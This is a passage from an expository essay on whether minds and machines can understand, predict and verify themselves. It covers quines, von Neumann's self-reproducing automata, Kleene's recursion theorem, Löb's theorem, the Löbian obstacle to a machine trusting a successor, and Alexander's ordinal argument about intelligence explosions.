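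"Eventually" could be a very long time. After one year, the fast mind would have done a thousand years of thinking, and nobody would live long enough to repeat it unaided. Deutsch answers that people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. A commenter on the forum post agreed that if engineers slowly added better hardware to his brain, his future self might come to understand anything. But he thought this future self could not explain it all to his present self, any more than he could have explained to his kindergarten self how physics uses advanced algebra.

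### Explanations too long to survey

Suppose that the shortest full explanation of a mind filled a billion pages. Reading it at a page a minute without stopping would take about 1,900 years, so no person could read all of it. Philosophers who have replied to McGinn disagree about whether people would still have access to such an explanation.

*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) argues that people may be able to represent the answer to a problem even if they never feel that they grasp it. On this view, the billion pages could be within human reach. *An Evaluation of McGinn's Thesis of Cognitive Closure* replies that a person must also grasp the answer herself.

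To improve itself, a mind needs to be able to use an explanation of how it works to change its design on purpose, but it might not need to grasp the whole explanation at once. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of Deep Blue, a chess program that engineers wrote by hand. They can inspect any piece of its code and see what it does and how it relates to the rest. They understand how the program chooses its moves, although none of them could follow every calculation behind a single move.

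A billion-page explanation could be useful in the same way if the reader could find the pages that bear on a particular change and ignore the rest, but it would be much less useful if the effect of every change depended on all billion pages. Language models may be closer to the second case. *If Anyone Builds It* warns that there may be no short and complete description of how one works, because the machinery behind a single behaviour could be in a thousand places. It adds that researchers might still understand such models one day.

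### What each view predicts about raising intelligence

People have not yet worked out how their minds produce thought, but this does little to decide between the three views. They might be below Hofstadter's threshold, they might lack a concept they need, or they might need more time. McGinn called the long failure to explain consciousness suggestive but not conclusive. Success would be more informative, because a good theory of how brains solve problems would show that people are above Hofstadter's threshold, and a good theory of how brains produce consciousness would refute McGinn.

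If Hofstadter's comparison with giraffes is right, minds that become intelligent enough will understand the principles on which they work. People might not have to reach that level themselves. They could build a machine that reached it, provided they could do so without first understanding their own minds. If human brains worked on the same principles as the machine, it could then explain them too.

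If McGinn is right, a mind that forms concepts as people do will never explain its own consciousness, however intelligent it becomes. Such a mind could still learn enough about its memory and reasoning to improve them. An intelligence explosion could therefore occur among machines that did not know whether or why they were conscious.

In Deutsch's view, greater intelligence brings no new kind of self-understanding. Machines with more speed and memory would reach the same explanations as people, only sooner. Deutsch concludes that such machines need not surpass people as far as people surpass insects, because people can use the same technology to think faster. If he is right, people could in principle follow anything the machines discovered. A singularity could still happen if the machines improved much faster than people, but people would then fall behind because they lacked speed and memory.

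## What a program can know about its own code and behaviour

Deutsch's claim that people can understand anything rests on the theory of computation, which also contains exact results about what a program can find out about itself. If Deutsch is right that brains are computers, these results apply to people as well as machines. Some show that a very short program can contain a complete copy of its own code. Others set limits, mostly on how well a program can predict its own behaviour.

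### A program that prints itself

Putting the word "print" in front of a text gives a program that prints that text, but, as *Programs as Diagrams* (2022) points out, the program is longer than the text it prints. Adding the missing word to the text makes the program longer again, so this method never produces a program that prints all of its own text.

A quine is a program that prints its own text without reading it from a file. Hofstadter named it after the logician Willard Van Orman Quine. It works by using one piece of text twice, as in this English version:

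> Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Someone who follows this instruction writes the phrase once without quotation marks and once with them, which reproduces the whole line. A quine in the programming language Python works the same way:

`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The text between the single quotation marks is data, which the program stores under the name c. The instructions in the last part, `print(c % c)`, insert a quoted copy of this text into itself at `%r`, turn the double percent sign into a single one, and print the result, which is the program itself.

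A quine's data describes its instructions but not itself. It doesn't need to describe itself, because the instructions can produce that description by quoting the data. This is how a quine avoids the endless series of additions.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

The mathematician John von Neumann designed a machine on the same plan. He presented the theory in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, and Arthur Burks later edited and completed his work as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an almost unlimited supply of simple parts, which it could pick up and join together. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe its four components:

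- The constructor can build any machine from a blueprint of that machine.
- The copier duplicates blueprints.
- The controller starts the constructor and the copier in the right order.
- The blueprint describes the constructor, the copier and the controller.

To reproduce, the controller first has the copier make two copies of the blueprint. The constructor follows one copy to build a new constructor, copier and controller. The controller then attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it. The new machine can then reproduce in the same way.

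The blueprint does not have to describe itself, because the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. Living cells also use DNA both as instructions for building and as something to copy, although von Neumann gave his lectures before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

*From Idea to Reality* explains that von Neumann wanted machines that could do useful tasks as well as reproduce, and whose tasks could become more complex as the machines evolved. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* reports that he thought self-replication was trivial, since crystals achieve it without becoming more complex. It seemed puzzling that machines could produce more complex ones, because a machine that makes things is usually more complicated than what it makes.

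He answered that below a critical size, "complication is degenerative", and machines can build only machines simpler than themselves. Above that size, a machine can build others that are as complex as itself or more so, and the process can "become explosive". By "complication" he meant the ability to do difficult things, but he gave no way to measure it.

Zhang and colleagues identify the critical size with the ability to reproduce. But crystals can reproduce, and Burks later gave an even simpler example, a grid in which cells in state one copy themselves because any cell next to them also enters state one. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also quotes a remark that a machine needs far less than a universal constructor to replicate. The critical size makes more sense as the point at which a machine can build from any blueprint, including one for a machine more complex than itself.

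This doesn't explain where the better blueprint comes from. In von Neumann's design, a machine can carry an extra component that plays no part in reproduction, and the blueprint describes this component too. Random damage to the blueprint may leave the machine's offspring unable to reproduce. But if the damage changes only the description of the extra component, the offspring inherit the change, and natural selection can preserve it when it is useful. The machines could therefore become more complex over many generations without any of them knowing how they worked. Von Neumann showed that a machine can build something more complex than itself, which is much easier than designing it.

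### Kleene's recursion theorem

The logician Stephen Kleene published a general result about programs and their own code in 1938. According to *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013), he essentially constructed a self-reproducing program in his proof, long before anyone had built a computer.

To state the theorem, give every program a number that encodes its text, and write φ_e(y) for the output of program e on input y. Let g(x, y) be any function that a program can compute. Kleene's second recursion theorem states that there is a program e such that, for every input y,

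φ_e(y) = g(e, y).

In other words, whatever a program can do with code it receives as input, some program can do with its own code. If g(x, y) is x, then e prints its own code and is a quine. If g(x, y) is the number of characters in x, then e prints its own length.

*Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) gives the proof in one line. It uses the fact that a two-input program can be turned into a one-input program by writing the first input into its code. For any two-input program x, let S(x) be the program that results from writing x's own code into x as its first input. Let t be the program that, given x and y, computes g(S(x), y), and let e be S(t). Running e on y means running t on its own code and y, which gives g(S(t), y) = g(e, y).

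A program therefore needs very little to use its own code. It can refer to itself without any intelligence, although self-reference is sometimes treated as a mark of high intelligence. The Python quine above has 41 characters, and by 2020 programmers had found one in JavaScript with only 21. The theorem even holds for some simple programming languages in which every program finishes, although these languages cannot express every possible computation.

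Kleene's theorem does not imply that every program has access to its own code. An ordinary program for adding two numbers, for example, contains no copy of itself. Zhang and colleagues, whose work builds on the theorem, conjecture that sustained self-improvement requires a program that can simulate itself. They stress that the theorem shows only that such programs exist, not that any particular language model is one.

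A program can also have its own code without understanding it. If a programmer made a mistake in the stored text of a quine, nothing in the quine could detect it. Finding the mistake would require another program, or a longer version of the quine, with some standard for what the code should do.

### A machine that contradicts its own prediction

Imagine a machine that prints 0 or 1 at the end of every minute. Thirty seconds earlier, it has to announce on a screen which it will print. But its engineer has wired the screen to the printer so that the machine always prints the opposite of its announcement.

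Let a be the announcement and p the number that the machine prints. The machine is wired so that p = 1 − a, but the announcement is correct only if p = a. Both equations hold only if a = 1/2, which the machine can neither announce nor print. A faster processor or a larger memory would not help, because both possible announcements are wrong.

An observer can still predict perfectly what the machine prints. If she sees a 0 on the screen, she knows that a 1 will follow. She could even work out the printed number from the state of the machine before the announcement, as long as her prediction did not affect what appeared on the screen.

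The machine could also contain a full diagram of its own wiring and use it to explain correctly why its announcements fail. It would then know its own design but still be unable to announce what it was about to print. A mind's failure to predict its own behaviour is therefore poor evidence that it doesn't understand itself.

An engineer could easily cut the wire, and few real machines are built to contradict themselves. Such machines matter because a prediction method that works for *all* programs would have to work for them too.

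### Why a program cannot always foresee its own run

Some programs finish, while others run forever. The halting problem is to determine, for any program, whether it will finish. A checker that could always do this would be useful to programmers, but Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no such checker can exist, and Kleene's theorem gives a short proof.

Assume that some checker always predicts correctly whether a program will finish or run forever. Kleene's theorem implies that there is a program that applies the checker to its own code, then loops forever if the checker predicts that it will finish and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker is wrong about this program in both cases, which contradicts the assumption.

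A checker could still be right about most of the programs people write if it were allowed to answer "don't know" about the others. It could also answer any question about what a program does within a time limit. For example, it could find out whether a program finishes within a million steps by running it for that many steps.

Yampolskiy mentions a related result, Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can test every possible program for a given feature of behaviour, unless all programs have that feature or none do. His example of such a feature is being very intelligent. This limit is a problem for a machine that tries to improve itself by searching through arbitrary programs. Yampolskiy accepts that programs designed for a specific goal can avoid the problem, though he thinks they would still be hard to test.

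The contrary program also shows that predicting what a program will do can't always be faster than running it. Suppose a predictor needed only 500,000 steps to work out what any program would print in its first million. A program could run this predictor on its own code, taking a little over 500,000 steps, and then print something other than the prediction before its millionth step. Every predictor of this kind must therefore be wrong about some program. A faster computer would not help a program to predict itself, because it would speed up the rest of the program too.

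Many programs allow shortcuts. A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time does about a million additions, but a simple formula gives the answer, 500,000,500,000, almost at once. Yampolskiy suggests that a self-improving system may be "computationally irreducible", meaning that nobody can find out what it will do without going through all the steps. He writes that an agent "cannot predict what it will think without thinking it first". This is too strong if it covers every kind of prediction, because someone about to multiply 17 by 23 can predict that she will get an odd number between 340 and 460 before she works out that the answer is 391.

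A program can try to predict its own behaviour by simulating itself. Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that simulates its own code for up to a fixed number of steps. They need the limit because the form of the theorem they use requires a procedure that always finishes. They call this "introspection", following the mathematician Nigel Cutland, but it isn't introspection in the usual sense, because anyone with a copy of the code could run the same simulation.

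A program cannot predict its own future by simulating itself. If simulating one step takes ten steps, the program will have simulated only its first 100 steps by the time it has taken 1,000. The simulation falls further behind the longer it runs, so it only reproduces what the program has already done. Self-simulation is more useful for hypothetical questions, such as how the program would respond to an input it has not received, or how it would behave if one of its instructions were different.

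### Popper and MacKay on predicting oneself

The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar argument about physical machines in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950). He considered a deterministic calculating machine given the task of predicting its own future. The machine needs an up-to-date description of itself, but producing the description changes its state, and the description must then include that change as well. Popper compared this to Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who spends a year writing about the first day of his life.

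Popper concluded that no such machine can fully predict its own future, and that even classical physics is in this sense indeterministic. The second conclusion follows only if determinism means that someone inside the world could predict everything in it. Determinism more commonly means that the present state of the world and the laws of nature fix what happens next. The machine that contradicts its announcements is deterministic by this definition, and an outside observer can confirm this by predicting what it does.

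In *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960), the physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay applied this kind of reasoning to people. Suppose a scientist knows everything about a woman's brain and predicts that she will order tea. If she reads the prediction and believes it, her brain changes, because beliefs depend on the state of the brain, and the description the scientist used to make the prediction is then out of date.

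The scientist could instead write a full account of the woman's brain that includes her belief in the account, and predict that she will order tea if she believes it. But if she rejects the account, her brain will not be in the state it describes, so she will have been right to reject it. MacKay concluded that there is no complete prediction of her choice that she would be correct to believe and mistaken to reject.

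MacKay's argument depends on the prediction being complete enough to include the woman's own beliefs, so it has less force against partial predictions. If she predicts that she will still speak English tomorrow, she is almost certainly right, because her belief has almost no effect on the outcome. A prediction can also be right when believing it does affect the outcome. For instance, a student might study for two hours plus half the number of hours she expects to study. If she expects to study for four hours, she will study for four hours.

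### Breuer on measuring one's own state

There are limits to how well a system can determine its present state, as well as predict what it will do later. The physicist Thomas Breuer showed in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995) that no observer inside a system can distinguish all of the system's present states.

In Breuer's proof, the observer, or the instrument she uses, is only part of the system. Breuer assumes that at least two possible states of the whole system leave this part in exactly the same state. When the part is in that state, nothing about it can indicate which of these states the whole system is in. The proof applies to classical and quantum systems, whether or not they are deterministic.

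For example, a machine with ten on-off switches might use three of them as a display to record what it measures about itself. The machine has 1,024 possible states but the display has only eight, so each reading is compatible with 128 states of the machine. Adding three switches to the display gives it 64 possible readings, but the machine then has 8,192 possible states, so each reading is still compatible with 128. An outside instrument with enough switches of its own could tell all these states apart.

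Breuer's conclusion depends on his assumption. Suppose the display had seven switches, and each copied one of the seven switches outside it. If the copying could never fail, only 128 combinations of the 14 switches would occur after a measurement, and each reading would identify one of them. The machine would then have an exact record of its present state. But it could not use the display to check that the copying had worked, because a faulty copy could give the same reading as an accurate one.

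### Whether a self-model fills all of a system's memory

The machine with seven copied switches uses half of its memory to record the other half, which helps in assessing Yampolskiy's claim that a self-model would take up all of a system's memory. The claim is correct if the system's memory is already full and it needs an exact, uncompressed copy of its current state, because it has nowhere to put the copy.

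A program can copy its code more easily than its full current state. In the Python quine, 21 of the 41 characters are data, so about half of the program is a description of itself. Zhang and colleagues point out that extending such a program normally means adding everything twice, once to the data and once to the instructions, though a program can sometimes avoid this by storing its data in compressed form. A quine uses the same data to produce both its instructions and the data itself, so, at least for its code, it also avoids Yampolskiy's problem that each addition to a self-model needs modelling too.

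Whether a system can compress a description of its current *state* depends on the state. No method can shorten the descriptions of all states, because there are fewer short descriptions than states. Fewer than one in 500 of a memory's possible states have descriptions that can be shortened by ten bits or more. If a system's memory looked like the result of random coin tosses, Yampolskiy would be nearly right.

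But programs do not fill their memories at random. For example, a 10,000-bit program might receive no input and use a million bits of memory. After a billion steps, the contents of the memory may look random, but they can still be specified exactly as "what this program produces in a billion steps". That description takes the 10,000 bits of the program and about 30 more for the number of steps, which is about one per cent of the size of the memory.

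To recover the full contents of the memory from the short description, the program would have to repeat the billion steps in another million bits of memory, which it may not have. Input from outside also makes the description longer, because the program needs that input to reconstruct its exact state. A system that has learned from a whole library would have to include the library in its description.

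Most uses of a self-model don't require a program to know its exact state. A program that is running slowly might need to know only that it spends 80 per cent of its time on one search. That fact takes up almost no memory, however large the program is. Zhang and colleagues accept a similar point about language models, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. They think a model would need an adequate description of its relevant structure to modify itself completely, but not necessarily a literal copy of every weight.

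### Which limits more speed or memory would relax

More memory lets a system store a copy of its code, keep a longer record of its past and use a more detailed self-model. More speed lets it simulate more steps of its own code in a given time. Both help it answer any question about what a program will do within a set time.

A larger computer could in principle solve the halting problem for a smaller one, because real computers have limited memory. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states. If it receives no input and runs for more than 2^n steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat itself forever. Checking this way is hopeless in practice for all but the tiniest memories. With only 300 bits, the number of states is about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

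No increase in speed or memory would let a machine correctly announce an output that it is wired to contradict, always judge correctly whether programs finish, or always predict its own run in fewer steps than the run takes. If Breuer's assumption holds, an observer inside a system can never distinguish all of the system's present states. Löb's theorem also permanently limits what a reasoning system can prove about its own soundness.

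Under all of these permanent limits, a machine can still study a smaller machine, including an earlier version of itself. A new version with ten times the memory could store the old version's complete state and run it on any input, but it could not do the same with its own state. Hayek expected the same of minds, which he thought could explain simpler minds but not themselves.

A program can improve itself without foreseeing everything that it or its successor will do. If it rewrites its sorting code, it can compare how fast the old and new versions sort a thousand lists. It can sometimes also prove that the new version sorts every list correctly, since the halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out only a method that works for every program.

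## Whether a machine can know that its own reasoning is sound

A program that proves its new sorting code correct relies on its own reasoning. If that reasoning were faulty, the proof would not show that the code is correct. A machine might therefore try to prove that its reasoning is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, before it changes itself. Two theorems of mathematical logic show that a consistent machine cannot prove this about its reasoning as a whole. Some writers have concluded from such theorems that a mind could never find out which machine it is, or that machines are unlikely to design others more intelligent than themselves.

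### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms, rules of inference, and a mechanical way to check whether a series of statements is a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms for the whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Every sound system is consistent, because a statement and its opposite cannot both be true.

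Kurt Gödel gave every proof a code number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. An inconsistent system proves everything, including that 2 ≠ 2, so "Peano arithmetic is consistent" becomes "no number is the code of a proof that 2 ≠ 2". The notation □P means "the system T proves P". The statement that T is consistent is then ¬□(2 ≠ 2), where ¬ means "not". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, T does not prove ¬□(2 ≠ 2).

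Suppose that Peano arithmetic is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe. It can then prove, for any particular number, that the number is not the code of a proof that 2 ≠ 2. But it cannot prove that this is true of all numbers, which would amount to proving its own consistency. A stronger system, such as the set theory in which most mathematicians work, can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but if the stronger system is itself consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Such a proof would give little reason to trust a system, since an inconsistent system can also prove that it is consistent.

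A system T that could prove its own soundness would be able to prove □P → P ("if T proves P, then P is true") for every statement P. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove □P → P only if T can also prove P.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. Nobody has proved or refuted it. Most mathematicians would immediately accept the statement "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true." But Peano arithmetic can prove that statement only if it can also prove the conjecture. In general, a system can prove "if this system proves S, then S is true" only when it can prove S.

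Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose T proves □P → P, and add ¬P to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system can prove that T does not prove P, because otherwise P would be true. If T does not prove P, then adding ¬P causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. Since adding ¬P to T leads to a contradiction, T proves P.

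### A machine that cannot find out which machine it is

In *Minds, machines and Gödel*, the philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) used Gödel's work to argue that minds are not machines. Gödel showed how to write, for any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, a statement H that amounts to "this machine does not prove H". The machine cannot prove H, but Lucas thought a person can see that H is true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas's argument is correct, it is impossible to build a machine with the same mental abilities as a human being.

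In *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, first published in 1967, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf (2003) found a gap in this argument. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the machine is consistent, then H is true, and the machine can prove that conditional statement too. To go further than the machine, Lucas needs to know that the machine is consistent.

Benacerraf then rebuilt the argument to find out what does follow. Suppose that a woman can prove only true statements, and that she wonders whether some machine M can prove everything she can. Benacerraf makes three assumptions:

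1. She can prove that M's theorems include basic arithmetic.
2. She can prove that everything M proves follows from things she can prove.
3. M can prove everything she can.

Since she can prove only truths, she can argue that her own theorems are consistent. By the second assumption, she can then prove that M is consistent, and the first lets her write this as a statement of arithmetic about M's program. By the third, M can prove the same statement. But a machine that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so M proves falsehoods. By the second assumption, these falsehoods follow from things she can prove, which contradicts the premise that she can prove only truths.

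At least one assumption must therefore be false. Lucas would reject the third and conclude that she is not a machine. Benacerraf points out that she could just as well reject one of the others. She might be a machine whose program is too complicated for her to discover. Benacerraf concludes that if he is a machine, his nature prevents him from following Socrates' instruction to know himself.

Even if someone gave her a listing of her own program and told her it was a stranger's, she could not prove both of the first two assumptions about it. If she instead received the machine as a sealed box, she could watch what it printed, but she might never be able to work out its program.

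Lucas replied in *Satan stultified* that Benacerraf had mistaken his argument for a single proof, when it was a method for refuting any particular machine that someone proposed as a model of the mind. Benacerraf had already considered this contest. The person proposing the machines is only human and may be unable to design one as complicated as Lucas, so beating every machine this opponent can build would not show that Lucas could beat every possible machine. Lucas would also need some way to know that each proposed machine was consistent.

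In *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, the philosopher Stewart Shapiro (2006) accepts the result but limits it to mathematical proof. If an idealised person is a certain machine, he cannot *prove* that he is that machine, but he might have very good evidence for it. Shapiro adds that Gödel made essentially the same point in a lecture. Benacerraf's remark about Socrates is therefore too strong. A neuroscientist would not need mathematical proof to know how her brain works, just as biologists do not need it to know that the heart pumps blood.

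### Knowing one's code or knowing one's soundness

In the 1980s the logician William Reinhardt proved that a machine which knows only truths cannot know both its own code and its own soundness. Samuel Alexander gives a short proof in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011).

Suppose we ask an idealised machine to list everything it knows, cut it off from the world, and let it run forever. Its list includes every logical consequence of what it knows. A machine that lists nothing is sound but not very useful, while one that lists every statement is unsound, because some statements are false. A machine that lists exactly the consequences of Peano arithmetic is sound but, by Löb's theorem, does not know that it is.

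Now suppose that a sound machine runs program number e. Gödel's method produces a sentence R that amounts to "program e never lists R". If the machine knows that it runs program e, and also knows that it is sound, it can reason as follows:

1. If R is false, program e lists R.
2. Program e lists exactly what this machine knows, so this machine knows R.
3. Everything this machine knows is true, so R is true.
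4. R is therefore true even on the assumption that it is false, so R is true.

The machine has now proved R, so it knows R, and program e lists R. But R is the claim that program e never lists R, so R is false. The machine therefore knows a falsehood, which contradicts the assumption that it is sound.

Step 2 uses the machine's knowledge of its code, and step 3 uses its knowledge of its soundness. The proof needs both, and logicians have shown that a machine can have either one alone. Reinhardt conjectured that a machine could know both that it was sound and that it was *some* machine, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000. Carlson's machine knows that some program lists exactly what it knows, but it doesn't know which program. In the same way, somebody can know that one of a million lottery tickets will win without knowing which one.

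Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, uses Kleene's recursion theorem to construct the opposite of Carlson's machine. It knows exactly which program it runs, and everything it knows is true, but it does not know that everything it knows is true. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) explains that Carlson's machine was much harder to construct because it had to know its own soundness.

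These results change the meaning of Benacerraf's conclusion, because he assumed that the woman could prove her own theorems consistent. If she gives up that certainty, his argument no longer rules out her learning her program. A mind that wants to improve itself would gain from giving it up, since it must know its design to change it but does not need a guarantee that it never makes mistakes. People and present AI systems could not have such a guarantee anyway, because they do make mistakes.

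### The Löbian obstacle to trusting a successor

A machine that builds a successor needs some reason to trust it. Suppose a parent machine takes an action only if it can prove the action is safe, and is deciding whether to build a more intelligent child machine that follows the same rule. The parent cannot predict everything the child will do, since if it could, there would be little point in building the child. It must therefore prove that whatever the child does will be safe.

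The parent knows that the child will take an action only after proving it safe. To conclude that the action is safe, the parent also needs to know that if the child proves an action safe, it is safe. If parent and child use the same system T, this has the form □P → P. By Löb's theorem, the parent can prove it only if it can also prove directly that the action is safe. To approve the child in general, the parent would have to prove that every action the child might take is safe, including the dangerous ones. A sound parent cannot do that, so it cannot approve a child that reasons exactly as it does.

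Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post announcing their paper, explains that they wanted to model "tiling" agents. These would approve building agents very like themselves, so that the pattern repeated across generations like tiles on a floor.

The parent *can* approve a child that uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that T₀ is sound, T₂ be T₁ plus the assumption that T₁ is sound, and so on. A machine that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a child that uses T₉₉, and that child can approve one that uses T₉₈. After a hundred generations, the machines use Peano arithmetic and cannot approve a child that uses even that. The descendants may be much faster than the first machine, but each can prove less than its parent.

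In an online exchange titled *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, one person suggests getting around the obstacle by accepting a change only if it comes with a proof that it is safe. This would exclude safe changes that can't be proved safe, which he thinks is no great loss. The reply is that this rule itself leads to the obstacle. A machine could use it to approve many ordinary changes, such as a faster way to sort lists, but could not use it to replace its proof checker with an equally strong one, because it cannot prove that the new checker will approve only safe changes.

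A machine could avoid the problem by never replacing its checker. Its other parts might still improve a lot, but it could not use a stronger proof system even if it discovered one.

Another reply is that machines could rely on probability instead of proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. A machine that thinks its successor's reasoning is 99 per cent likely to be right has not proved □P → P. Demski and colleagues therefore study agents that choose whatever they expect to have the best results on average. They say an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version when given the chance.

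Demski and colleagues prove two simple theorems about agents that can modify themselves. The first concerns an agent that chooses all its future responses at once. If the results depend only on how the agent behaves, and not on how it thinks, then it never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, because it could get the same results by behaving that way from the start. They regard this theorem as unrealistic because the agent does not really have to trust a later self whose decisions it has already made.

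Their second theorem is about an agent that makes one choice at a time. Such an agent can work against itself. Suppose it has to choose twice between pressing a red button and a green one, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It always knows which of the two choices it is making. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its other choice is red, it expects $4 from pressing red and $2 from pressing green, so it presses red. It would have done better to modify itself in advance into an agent that always presses green.

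The second theorem assumes that the agent never faces traps like this one. Demski and colleagues admit that the agent then trusts itself only because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. They describe their results as mathematical sketches. Using probabilities removes the conflict with Löb's theorem, but a machine still needs good evidence to assign a high probability to its successor being right.

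### Alexander's argument against an intelligence explosion

The shrinking series of systems from T₁₀₀ to T₀ suggests that if each machine is certain about its successor, the successors must get weaker and weaker. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) proves a theorem of this kind and uses it to argue against an intelligence explosion.

He measures intelligence with ordinals, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and all the other whole numbers comes ω, the smallest ordinal greater than all of them. Then come ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and later ω·2 and ω². Alexander uses programs that print other programs as names for ordinals. Each program names the smallest ordinal that is greater than all those named by the programs it prints:

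- The program "End" prints nothing, so it names 0.
- A program that prints "End" names 1.
- A program that prints the program for 1 names 2.
- A program that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, forever, names ω.

Somebody could write the programs for 0, 1 and 2 by repeating the same step. To write the program for ω, she has to notice the pattern and find a way to produce all of it at once. Getting to ω² takes another such leap, and there is always a further one. Alexander conjectures that each leap needs more intelligence than those before it. He therefore defines an agent's intelligence as the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which the agent, given unlimited time, knows a name. The agent must also know that the name refers to an ordinal.

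In Alexander's terms, agent A "totally endorses" agent B if A knows B's code and knows that B is sound. (He calls soundness "truthfulness".) His theorem states that A is then more intelligent than B, provided that both know one basic fact about ordinals, that a program which prints only names of ordinals is itself such a name. The proof has five steps:

1. Because A knows B's code, A can write a program p that prints every program B knows to name an ordinal.
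2. Because A knows that B is sound, A knows that everything p prints really does name an ordinal.
3. By the basic fact about ordinals, A knows that p names an ordinal too.
4. That ordinal is the smallest one greater than every ordinal for which B knows a name, which is B's intelligence.
5. A therefore knows a name for an ordinal as high as B's intelligence, so A's own intelligence is higher.

For example, if B can name all the whole numbers and nothing higher, its intelligence is ω. Program p then names ω, so A's intelligence is at least ω + 1.

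Every descending sequence of ordinals ends. The first step down from ω can lead to any whole number, but if it leads to a million, at most a million steps remain. An endless chain of agents, each totally endorsing the next, would be an endless descent in intelligence, so no such chain can exist. Alexander points out that this conclusion can be stated without his measure of intelligence, so it should interest people who reject that measure.

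Alexander applies the theorem to machines that design other machines. The designer presumably knows the new machine's code. To make the new machine highly intelligent, the designer should ensure that it believes no mathematical falsehoods. The designer would then totally endorse the new machine, which by the theorem would be less intelligent than the designer. The new machine could learn more after it was finished, but Alexander answers that someone could tell the designer exactly what the new machine had observed. He concludes that an intelligence explosion is not inevitable even if people build very advanced AI, though he does not claim to have ruled one out.

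Alexander allows an exception for designers who collaborate but keep secrets from each other. Suppose two machines each write half the code for a third, and neither shows its half to the other. Neither knows the whole code, so neither totally endorses the third machine, which could therefore be more intelligent than both. He compares this to the Knight-Darwin law, a biological principle that organisms cannot form an endless chain in which each produces the next asexually.

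### Whether designers know that what they build is sound

The theorem is correct, but Alexander's application of it assumes that designers know their creations to be sound. A designer can try to build a sound machine without knowing whether it is sound. In the simplest case, a machine copies itself, which it can do because it can know its own code and write it out. The copy is exactly as intelligent as the original, so by Alexander's theorem the original cannot totally endorse it. Designing a machine and knowing all its code is therefore not enough for total endorsement.

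A machine can even design a successor that ranks above it on Alexander's measure. The machine he built in 2013 is sound and knows its own code, but it does not know that it is sound. It could write a successor with all its axioms and two more, one giving the older machine's code and the other stating that everything the older machine knows is true. Both new axioms are true, so the successor is sound. The successor totally endorses the older machine, and by the theorem it is more intelligent.

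The older machine cannot be certain that its successor is sound, because it would then also be certain of its own soundness. But it can still write the successor's code. If each new machine also knows its own code, the process can continue forever, because a sequence of ordinals can rise without end.

Adding an axiom would probably not make a machine better at designing machines, so these successors would not cause the explosion that Good expected. The example shows how far Alexander's measure is from intelligence as the ability to solve problems and reach goals. The measure doesn't depend on speed, because his agents have all eternity to list what they know, or on practical skill, because they do nothing in the world. Alexander notes that some very intelligent people have never heard of ordinals, and he accepts that any formal measure of intelligence has limits.

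These differences matter for chess programs. The engineers who wrote Deep Blue could check that it made only legal moves. They would rank above it on Alexander's measure because it contained nothing about ordinals, but it played chess much better than they did and beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

The same could happen with machines that design machines. Suppose each machine totally endorses its successor, which ranks slightly lower on Alexander's measure but thinks twice as fast. After twenty generations, the latest machine would think about a million times faster than the first. It would know names for fewer ordinals, but it might solve almost every practical problem sooner. The chain would have to end eventually, but it could be long enough for an intelligence explosion.

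The exception for secret-keeping is also much wider than it seems. A large computer program often has many programmers, none of whom knows all of its code. Developers of a language model have a complete copy of its weights, but they know that it sometimes states falsehoods, so they do not totally endorse it. Alexander's theorem therefore does not rule out either kind of designer building something more intelligent than themselves.

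### Confidence without proof

The theorems imply that a sound machine that knows its own code cannot also know that it is sound. It also cannot prove the soundness of another machine that it knows to be at least as strong, because that would prove its own soundness too. But it can prove that weaker machines are sound, and it can test itself and others and become very confident without being certain.

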